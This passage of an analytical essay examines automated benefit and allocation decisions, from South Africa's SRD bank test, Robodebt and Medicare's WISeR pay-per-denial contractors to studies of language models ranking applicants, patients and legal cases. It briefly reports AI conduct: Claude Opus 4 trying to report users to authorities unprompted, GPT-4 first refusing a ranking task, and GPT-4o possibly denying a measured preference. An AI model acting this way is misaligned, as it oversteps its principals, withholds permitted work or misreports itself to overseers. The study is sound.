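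The minister of social development made the decisive choice by signing the regulations, and programmers had little to do with it. The applicants said the Treasury had put pressure on the minister. The law requires the finance minister's agreement on money, but Judge Twala held that it does not let the finance minister dictate rules to reduce the number of recipients. The department left most of its defence in court to the Treasury. SASSA also had some discretion, because later regulations listed the applicant's declaration, a questionnaire, the databases and the bank check without ranking them. It preferred the bank check.

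The Treasury denied any ulterior purpose. It argued that no other method could prove income as reliably on such a scale, that any scheme paying out public money needs safeguards, and that a narrower definition of income could cost up to R60 billion more a year.

Nobody in the case suggested that officials wanted the money for themselves. They were protecting the public finances, a presumed public interest. Whether this counts as drift depends on whose purpose is the standard. The statute provides help for people who cannot support themselves, and refusing someone because he is holding funeral money clearly departs from that. But Parliament also voted the budget, and the Constitution requires social assistance only within the state's available resources. A government that wants to spend less can lower the grant openly and defend the cut, whereas the bank test made a saving look like a finding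 about the applicants' means.

Judge Twala himself allowed the government to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer told the court that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). In October the Treasury estimated that the grant's total annual cost would rise to about R74 billion if the ruling stood, so the estimates probably assume different increases in the grant and the limit.

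A lawyer for the department and SASSA said that replacing the software with officials would bring "administrative paralysis", since the system has about 15 million people in it. He accepted that old data could wrongly exclude someone, but said that person could appeal. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the applicants answered that 99% of appeals fail. That figure does little to show that the first decisions were right, because an appeal that allows no new evidence will mostly produce the same result. The judges asked why people who cannot afford a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices.

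The court had still not ruled in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The department was holding back its plan for longer-term income support until the ruling, and SASSA was still checking applicants' bank accounts every month.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to claim money back from people who had received benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The system divided the annual total evenly across the year and treated the result as fortnightly income, unless the person could prove otherwise.

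Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and receives benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She receives a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their income is irregular.

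The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the decisive choices to senior officials and ministers. Before the scheme, officials had sometimes averaged income, but they had also asked employers for records. The scheme shifted that work to recipients and was expected to bring the government large savings. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department had advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet still stated that it needed no new legislation. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and criticised senior officials for failing to give frank advice.

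As in South Africa, the officials who designed the scheme did not get the money. But delivering savings that ministers want may help officials' careers, so a private preference is easier to suspect here. The criterion was not weak, because the law required officials to use fortnightly income. Robodebt therefore shows that people can put an unlawful rule into software and apply it to hundreds of thousands of cases, which is closer to Citron's concern than to the problem of loose criteria.

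### A closed path on a screen

The choice can also be much smaller than a means test. Disability examiners who make first decisions for the US Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Talbert explains in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that eCAT leads examiners through five legal steps on a series of screens and then produces the official explanation of the decision. Judges who review the case rely heavily on that explanation.

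In version 9.0, the agency changed the tool so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, although the regulation stayed the same. Talbert objects that when software blocks a line of reasoning, that reasoning also disappears from the record. A judge reading the explanation cannot tell whether the examiner considered the rule and rejected it or never had the option.

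It is unclear whom this change helped. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work, and it generally supports refusing them benefits. Blocking it may have protected claimants from examiners who applied it wrongly, and the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was trying to prevent mistakes. Talbert gives no figures for the change's effect on decisions. The evidence shows that managers could change how examiners apply a regulation, but not that they did so to serve themselves or to change the law's purpose.

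In Talbert's other example, which had a larger effect, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend "release" from the tool its officers used to decide whether to detain people. A study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. He proposes that if a tool is mandatory, limits lawful reasoning and supplies the record that courts review, agencies should disclose such design features and consider consulting the public before making a major change. His proposal would not cover ordinary changes to a screen's layout.

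### Paying a contractor to find waste

The South African and Australian governments wanted their schemes to save them money. Medicare, the US programme for older and disabled people, has given private companies a share of the savings. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model pays six technology companies to review requests for treatment, with help from artificial intelligence. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either request advance approval for listed treatments, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, or have a company review the claim before Medicare pays it.

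Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and more detailed coverage rules specify what that means for many services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, says that WISeR leaves these criteria unchanged. CMS chose the services and the payment formula, while the companies choose the technology and judge whether each doctor's paperwork meets the criteria.

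CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases a company's payment on the average regional price of the service that the company refused to approve, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. A company earns nothing for a request that it approves. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* describes the payment as a share of the spending averted. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts that share at up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

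CMS has tried to counter this incentive. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company loses its payment if a refusal is overturned. CMS also audits the company's decisions and can reduce its payments for poor accuracy, demand a correction plan, or remove it from the programme.

A simple example suggests the limits of these safeguards. Suppose a service costs $1,000, the company's share is 20%, and each refusal costs the company $50 in clinicians' time and resubmissions. Refusing is profitable on average if the refusal has more than a 25% chance of standing, because 25% of the company's $200 share is $50. For a $10,000 service, the chance need only exceed 2.5%. Taking back the payment after a successful appeal removes the profit from that case but adds no penalty. Only the audits and the accuracy adjustment can make a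 doubtful refusal unprofitable on average, and they work only if CMS finds the mistake.

The payment also rises with the price of the service, whether or not the expensive services are the most wasteful. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from KFF, a health policy organisation, showing that skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the listed services in 2024. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in that spending largely to rising prices, which advance approval does not directly change.

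The first independent results, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, cover January to June 2026. The researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in the use of services that did not need approval. The programme therefore probably caused the fall. But some doctors may have stopped requesting approval, and Neprash says the study cannot yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

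Of the four systems, WISeR most clearly gives the decision-maker a private interest in one answer. A salaried examiner gains nothing directly from refusing a treatment. The study doesn't show that companies refused good requests for profit, since any honest review of wasteful treatments should also reduce their use. To test for drift, a researcher could have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals and approvals without knowing the company's decisions. If the company favoured its own profit, its mistakes would mostly be wrongful refusals, especially for expensive services.

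### Whether central choices are easier to correct

Defenders of central systems reply that a single choice is easier to find and change than the private habits of thousands of officials. Researchers needed about 140,000 decisions to reveal the differences among American asylum judges, whereas anyone could read South Africa's income limit in the regulations. Goldsmith and Yang also expect AI to help managers by leaving a clear trail of decisions and quickly flagging unusual ones. However, they also cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

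The change to South Africa's income limit supports the reply. Black Sash challenged the limit in June 2022, the government raised it in August, and by October SASSA was paying about 7.5 million people a month. Retraining could not have changed the decisions of thousands of caseworkers so fast. Central records also make errors easier to correct. In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund 470,000 Robodebt debts, which it could identify because the software had calculated them in the same way.

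The rest of the record is less encouraging.

| Choice | In use from | Early warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bank test | April 2022 | Court case, July 2023 | A court struck it down in January 2025, but SASSA still used it in late 2026 |
| Robodebt's averaging | 2015 | Internal legal advice, 2014 | The government stopped it in November 2019 |
| WISeR's reviews | January 2026 | CMS letters, January to March 2026 | CMS demanded corrections, and the programme continues |

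Most of the delay usually came after someone had found the fault. Government lawyers identified the problem with averaging before Robodebt began. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that they might win. The government conceded only when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

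CMS acted much more quickly with its contractors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that within three months it had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Those letters became public only on 27 October. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records in March and released the first thousand or so pages in September. Cohen (2026) describes these pages, which include reports of harm to patients, in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

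A central mistake also does more harm than one official's habitual mistake unless it is found much sooner. Suppose fifty caseworkers share an agency's files equally, and one of them applies a wrong test for ten years. Software that applies the same wrong test to every file affects as many people in about ten weeks, and Robodebt ran for more than four years.

These cases are notorious, so they cannot show how quickly agencies correct ordinary software. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, lists failures in Indiana, Michigan and Arkansas that also became known years late, through litigation. Agencies may fix many other faults before anyone sues, and some faults may never be discovered. eCAT has no delay to measure, because nobody has established whether closing the path was a mistake.

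The difference between CMS and the other two governments probably depends more on who would lose by admitting the fault than on how visible the fault was. CMS was criticising companies it had hired. Australian ministers and officials would have had to admit that their own scheme was unlawful and give up its savings, and South Africa's Treasury would have to pay people whom the bank test now excludes.

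## The view that language models bring leanings of their own

South Africa's officials at least chose the bank test, and a lawyer could find it in the regulations. An agency that asks a language model for the twenty applicants in "greatest need" may not have chosen any test. The model still returns twenty names, so something other than the agency's instruction must have determined whether a pensioner or a family made the list. Some computer scientists and legal scholars argue that models fill such gaps with leanings that come from their training and that the agency may not know about.

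### Where a model gets its answer

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and the model learns which ideas usually go together. If most writing about hardship mentions children, the model may rank families highly even though nobody decided it should.

The developer then adjusts the model using people's judgements. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, without letting it move too far from its earlier behaviour. The raters were probably comparing chatbot replies, not grant applications, but their choices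 can still affect how the model handles an application.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has used written principles to replace some of the raters' work. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, Constitutional AI. A model answers a request, a copy criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites it. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers, again using a random principle, and its choices replace those of the raters. Because the method applies one principle at a time, nobody has to decide which takes priority when two conflict.

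The model's list may also depend on the agency's wording and the order of the applications. For example, asking for applicants in "greatest need" may produce a different list from the same hundred files than asking for the "most deserving."

### When principles agree, conflict or run out

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure how much freedom a list of principles leaves to whoever applies it. For each pair of answers, they ask which answer each principle favours. There are three possible results:

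- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

When the principles agree, a judge has no discretion. When they conflict, the judge has to prefer one principle to another. When they give no reason to prefer one option over another, the judge can choose for any reason.

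The same method works for the hardship fund if the principles compare applicants instead of answers. Suppose the city has three principles, which favour people with lower incomes, people with children and people who are ill.

| Pair | Lower income | Children | Illness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Ana | Neither | Ana | Consensus on Ana |
| Carl and Dina | Carl | Dina | Neither | Conflict |
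| Eva and Finn | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

A caseworker who picks Ben has gone against the consensus. Buyl and colleagues define a judge's "arbitrariness" as the share of consensus pairs in which the judge goes against the consensus. If the caseworker compares 30 pairs, 10 of which have a consensus, and goes against it in two of those 10, her arbitrariness is 20%.

Her priorities show when principles conflict. Suppose there are 11 conflicts, each between two principles while the third is neutral. She sides with children over income in 2 of 3 conflicts, income over illness in 2 of 3, and children over illness in 4 of 5. Buyl and colleagues would call the first figure, 2/3, the "supremacy" of children over income. They then give each principle a weight, as chess ratings do for players, so that the gap between two weights predicts how often one principle beats the other.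 Weights of 1.39 for children, 0.69 for income and 0 for illness reproduce all three results.

The distance between two judges is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. A model that puts income first, children second and illness third disagrees with the caseworker about one pair in three, so the distance is 33%. Two unrelated rankings would be 50% apart on average. The measure ignores how strongly a judge prefers one principle to another. A model that ranked the principles as the caseworker does but sided with children over income 99 times in 100 would be at a distance of zero from her, although it would often pick different applicants.

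### What the measures found

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public collections of human choices between chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU). They used 21 principles, such as "avoid racism and sexism" and "be obedient". GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Human raters went against a consensus among the principles in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's.

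| Judge | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Distance from human ranking, Anthropic data | Distance from human ranking, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on the raters' choices | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67% | 50% | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a reward model | 9% | 60% | 44% | 48% |
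| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |

GPT-4o's near-perfect record is suspect because its own judgments also determined what the principles required, so the test mostly measured its self-consistency. This affects every other row too, because a rater who read a principle correctly would count as arbitrary if GPT-4o's reading was wrong.

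"Consensus" is also weaker than it sounds, because a single principle can produce it while the other twenty are indifferent, and each principle was indifferent in more than half of the pairs. The raters had not worked from this list, which Buyl and colleagues borrowed from another project, so they broke no instruction when they went against it. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. Because Anthropic's criteria were weak, the raters' own preferences went into the data.

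The reward models copied the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's ranking was further from the human one than a random ranking would be on average. Training barely changed the model, which went against the consensus in 66% of cases before training and 67% after. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model has the raters' priorities just because the reward model does. However, these were small models that the researchers trained themselves, and a large company's training may work better.

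The three commercial models ranked the principles similarly. They mostly put supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top, while the raters in Anthropic's data gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. If models from different companies share a leaning, changing supplier may not help an agency avoid it, and many agencies could depart from their purposes in the same direction. The measures remain useful, but all these models date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

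### Rules that models read differently

Models also disagree about what a single principle means. He et al. told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. During an imaginary lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. Asimov's text does not settle whether confinement counts as harm, and GPT-4 first locked them in the lift for their own safety, then released them because continued confinement might do more harm than good.

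In a larger test, five openly available models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules that He and colleagues had adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

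With five judges, small differences add up quickly. If each model independently departed from the usual reading one time in eight, the five would disagree in about half of the conversations. For them to disagree in 86%, each would have to depart one time in three. A rate of one in eight is compatible with fairly reliable judges, but one in three would be alarming in a benefits office.

He and colleagues also tested whether the models leaned towards broad or narrow readings. They told each model to read a rule broadly and then narrowly, kept the conversations where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without any guidance. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, although most read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism. If the same leaning appeared in benefits work, models would admit more applicants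 under a criterion such as "hardship" but refuse more under an exclusion such as "has other support".

They tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, much as canons of construction guide courts. Across the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, models without this guidance were the least consistent or close to it. The best guidance differed from rule to rule.

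The other remedy was to have a model rewrite the rule. He and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all interpreters agree, to 1, when they split evenly. Rewriting "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut disagreement from 0.41 to 0.03. All twelve interpreters in this test were the same model given different instructions, so other models might still disagree.

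Rewriting a rule can also change its meaning. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbade them to "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture could fail the original rule but would pass the new one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended. An agency using this method would need someone with authority to approve the new wording.

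### The developer's principles as a presumed public interest

When an agency's instructions don't settle a case, the developer's principles may decide it. They then serve as a presumed public interest, because they express a company's idea of what is good for people and no legislature has adopted them for the task. Anthropic's 2023 principles favoured answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" and answers "less risky for humanity in the long run". Few people would object to these in general, but they don't determine whether a family or a pensioner should get the last grant. A model trained on them may still favour one applicant over the other.

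Much could depend on such a list. Under one of the principles that Buyl and colleagues used, an AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Under another, it should put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". In the hardship fund, the first could move a grant to a recent refugee, and the second could move it to someone looking for work. The second would have the same effect as the earlier caseworker's preference for self-reliance.

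These statements were the starting point for a public consultation by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and cast more than 38,000 votes. The consultation gives the principles a better claim to represent the public than a company's private view. But the participants were choosing rules for a general chatbot, not deciding who should receive a city's money. An agency in another country has even less reason to accept their choices.

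A developer may also have private reasons for choosing its principles. Anthropic's 2023 list of principles included caution and conservative judgement, which can protect users from harm and the company from bad publicity. An outsider who sees only a cautious refusal can't tell which reason mattered more.

Published principles have an advantage over the intuitions of anonymous raters because a council can read them before it buys the model and write instructions to override the ones it dislikes. However, the council cannot tell from the text which principle prevailed in a particular file. He and colleagues add that courts can often look up the debates behind an unclear statute, but nobody keeps a comparable record for a model's principles. Training can also produce behaviour that no principle mentions. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities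 for serious wrongdoing, although the company had not explicitly told it to. He and colleagues suspect that vague principles about humanity's long-term good may lead to such behaviour, but they admit that the link is hard to prove.

The 2023 wording illustrates how such principles can fill a gap, but developers revise these documents, so it is not a reliable guide to how a current model will fill it.

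### Whether models have stable preferences

A model's leaning might be an accident of one prompt or reflect values that the model applies everywhere. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have coherent values. They made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that habitually picked the first option would appear indifferent.

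They then gave each outcome an average value and a spread, and used these to predict the model's choices. If two averages are one unit apart and their combined spread is also one unit, the model should pick the more valuable outcome 84% of the time. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest ones had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in less than 1% of cases, compared with 25% for random choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest average value more than 60% of the time. The values of larger models were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably due to overlapping training text.

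They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries on a five-point scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed that option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others.

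Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed, however, that GPT-4o might deny the preference if asked directly. Both teams found that the model's answer depends on whether it has to choose, but they disagree about which answer reveals more. The forced choice is closer to the real task when a model has allocative authority. A hardship fund with 20 grants and 100 applicants cannot record "no preference" for everyone. But in an asylum case, an agency could let the model answer "unclear" and pass the file to an official.

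Other results from Khan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with stable values. When they asked five models survey questions, reversing the order of the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural traits. Calling the model a "career coach" instead of a "hiring manager" could also change its ratings.

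An agency that tells a model to adopt local views may not fully correct its leaning. Khan and colleagues tested such instructions for 15 countries. With a simple instruction, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. With an optimised prompt, it was still about twice the gap between countries.

Mazeika and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both tested models from 2025 or earlier. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a harder test of coherence. For example, a judge who helps a household two months behind with the rent before a pensioner without heating should still do so when the household is four months behind. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better or worse than the last in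 one respect, and paired every statement with 30 unrelated ones for the models to choose between. A coherent model should choose each statement at least as often as the one below it on the ladder.

On average, the models did this without any reversals in only 59.5% of comparisons, although they ranked two rungs of the same ladder correctly 97% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better. Without extended reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, the middle version 54% and the full version 41%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle version still did best.

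The test is strict, because a model that got each of a ladder's six steps right 92% of the time would complete only about 60% of the ladders without a reversal. The models did respond to the rungs, since position on the ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, because the choices have a direction even when they don't form a consistent ranking.

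A high score can also hide a leaning. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80%, but its choices changed unusually little from rung to rung. A model that always preferred the household, however cold the pensioner became, would get a perfect score because it never reversed itself, even though it would be a bad judge of need.

The models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, and most coherent about protecting life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If they are right, models may be least predictable on contested ideas such as "merit", which legislatures also tend to leave vague.

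Other findings are similarly mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models made coherent economic choices, but that those choices also depended on an option's position and the other options offered. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work from models by offering outcomes the models preferred, and found no reliable effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the preferences researchers measure and what models do. These results give little reason to expect a model to work harder for an outcome it prefers, as a caseworker might when trying to help a friend.

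A leaning can matter to applicants even if the model has no stable values. An agency usually processes every file with the same prompt, format and model version, so a tendency that appears only under those conditions can still affect every applicant. A manager who replaces a five-point scale with a four-point one may change who gets a grant without realising it. Published tests of the model's values use different wording, so they may not reveal this effect. To find it, she would have to run the prompt on the agency's old files, changing details such as age and family size one at a time, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

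## What experiments show about language models as allocators and adjudicators

A manager who tests a model on old files has to distinguish random inconsistency, systematic bias, and changes in the answers that result from her rewording the criterion. Running the model several times and averaging the results reduces random inconsistency but does not remove systematic bias.

### Ranking homeless households

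In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested how language models would prioritize households for homeless services in St. Louis, where three of them had earlier studied caseworkers' departures from routine. The data were questionnaires answered by 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people between 2021 and 2024. The researchers gave a model the answers of two households and had it choose which should get transitional housing. Comparing every pair of single adults would have taken 52,650 requests, so they drew about 40% of the pairs at random. They then combined the results into a ranking in which a win over a household that often won counted for more. They ran the whole procedure twice with each model.

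The table gives the rank correlation between a model's two runs, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | Households | Llama-3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

These figures are very low. If a city paid the top 20 of 100 applicants and the correlation was 0.25, only about 6 of the 20 would be selected again on a second run. A lottery would reselect 4 of them on average.

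The two runs compared different random pairs, which explains part of the disagreement. But each run compared each single adult with about 130 others, so a consistent judge would have ranked them in nearly the same order both times.

The rankings also correlated only weakly with the two vulnerability scores that St. Louis uses (between −0.20 and 0.22). The prompt may partly explain this. It asked which household to prioritise and mentioned need and limited resources, but it did not include the federal policy of putting the most vulnerable first.

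Despite the noise, the models seem to lean slightly in opposite directions. All six of Llama's rankings correlated negatively with the main score, while all six of DeepSeek's correlated positively. If an agency averaged many of Llama's runs for single adults, the correlation would probably strengthen from −0.18 to nearly −0.4. The resulting list would vary less, but it would also more reliably place the people officially rated most vulnerable lower.

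The models were poor at predicting whom caseworkers had helped. Given a pair of single adults, only one of whom had received intensive housing, Llama ranked the recipient higher about 62% of the time, compared with 69% for the main official score and 50% for guessing. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing. Many of these cases depend on vacancies, so a weak prediction doesn't prove that a ranking was bad.

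The ranking test used two small models from 2024 because the researchers had to keep confidential records on their own computers. They also tested eight models, including larger ones such as GPT-4, on ten published pairs of households, asking about each pair ten times. These models mostly chose the same household each time they were asked about a pair, but in some pairs they chose the household more likely to return to homelessness and in others the one less likely to.

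The models chose much more consistently when the researchers showed them only a prediction of that risk. GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk household 94% of the time, while the other seven favoured the lower-risk one. The models seem to have stable leanings on whether to help the people who are worst off or those likely to do well, a question the prompt left open. Because the leaning depended on the model, an agency could settle this question unknowingly when it chose a supplier. GPT-4 at first refused on the ground that it was unqualified, but the researchers repeated the request until it chose, so the test hid a refusal that an office would want to know about.

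The same team repeated the ranking test in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) and added emergency patients, though again with models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters. This time they also checked within each run for circular preferences, like those Mazeika and colleagues had counted.

A model can have few circles and still produce a different ranking next time. Llama had the fewest circles in all four sets of cases but was never the most repeatable. Alibaba's Qwen was the most repeatable in all four but had the most circles in three. An agency that only checked whether a second run gave a similar list would therefore pick Qwen and miss its contradictions. Repeatability also improved with more comparisons per person, while the rate of circles stayed about the same, so adding comparisons can make a ranking look more reliable without improving the underlying judgements.

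Neither ranking test says much about the far larger models that an agency could buy in 2026.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They took 14 of these choices from an earlier experiment with people and gave each model the full set 60 times. The patients differed in age, in how much they drank, and in how many family members depended on them.

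When choosing which patient should receive a kidney, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models in the comparison went against their own most common choice only 0.2% to 6% of the time. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed from each other on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the kidney to the patient with fewer dependants, while GPT-4o gave it to the one with more if the patients were otherwise alike. In a separate test, the models rarely chose to toss a coin when the researchers offered that option.

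These are the models' own leanings, since no instruction told them how to weigh a patient's family. But the study compares many people with one model answering repeatedly, and each person might have been just as consistent as the model. The larger difference arises when many hospitals use the same model, because a patient whom only a minority of doctors would favour then has almost no chance of being chosen.

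Dickerson and colleagues changed the models' behaviour fairly easily by training them further on a small number of human decisions. The models' choices moved closer to people's, and the models became more willing to express indecision, though still less so than people. A hospital could use this method to correct a leaning it had found, but someone would first have to decide whose choices to copy. The researchers present their dilemmas as a way to isolate value judgements, but in real allocation, medical and legal rules would settle many of these dilemmas.

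### Deciding legal cases

Legal cases give researchers a firmer standard, because the law sometimes has an answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

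Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like a judge, with little success.

The model followed the legal wording more closely than the judges did, as defenders of automation would hope. But the comparison is small. If the judges were spread evenly, only about eight decided each version, so a few votes could change the result. A single appeal with a clear precedent also provides little evidence of how a model would decide whether fear is "credible".

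Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, comes closer to that problem because it varied how precise the law was. In the case, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, a passenger is hurt in an accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court has to use either a rule or a looser standard to decide which place's law applies. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while 61 federal judges often did not. The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a rule, but the difference could have been due to chance.

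The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, which is fair when the law is a rule. Under a standard, however, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion the standard was meant to give. GPT-5's perfect record could therefore mean that it found the right answer or that it used that discretion in the same way every time.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner gave several reasons not to replace judges with models. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he thinks a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and that an experiment leaves out the hierarchy of courts in which judges work. Similarly, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes child welfare caseworkers taking ambiguous cases to meetings with colleagues and supervisors, and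 finds that models on their own do not reproduce this process. A test that records one model's answer to one file cannot show whether such a meeting would have caught a mistake.

Models have done much worse when they had to write a ruling as well as choose a result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their statements were factually correct 72% of the time on average, but less than 40% of their legal reasoning was accurate. One examiner commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This was one exam in one country, and later models may do better, but the results suggest that a tribunal should read a model's reasons closely even if similar models choose the right outcome in simpler tests.

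### Whether models follow the criterion

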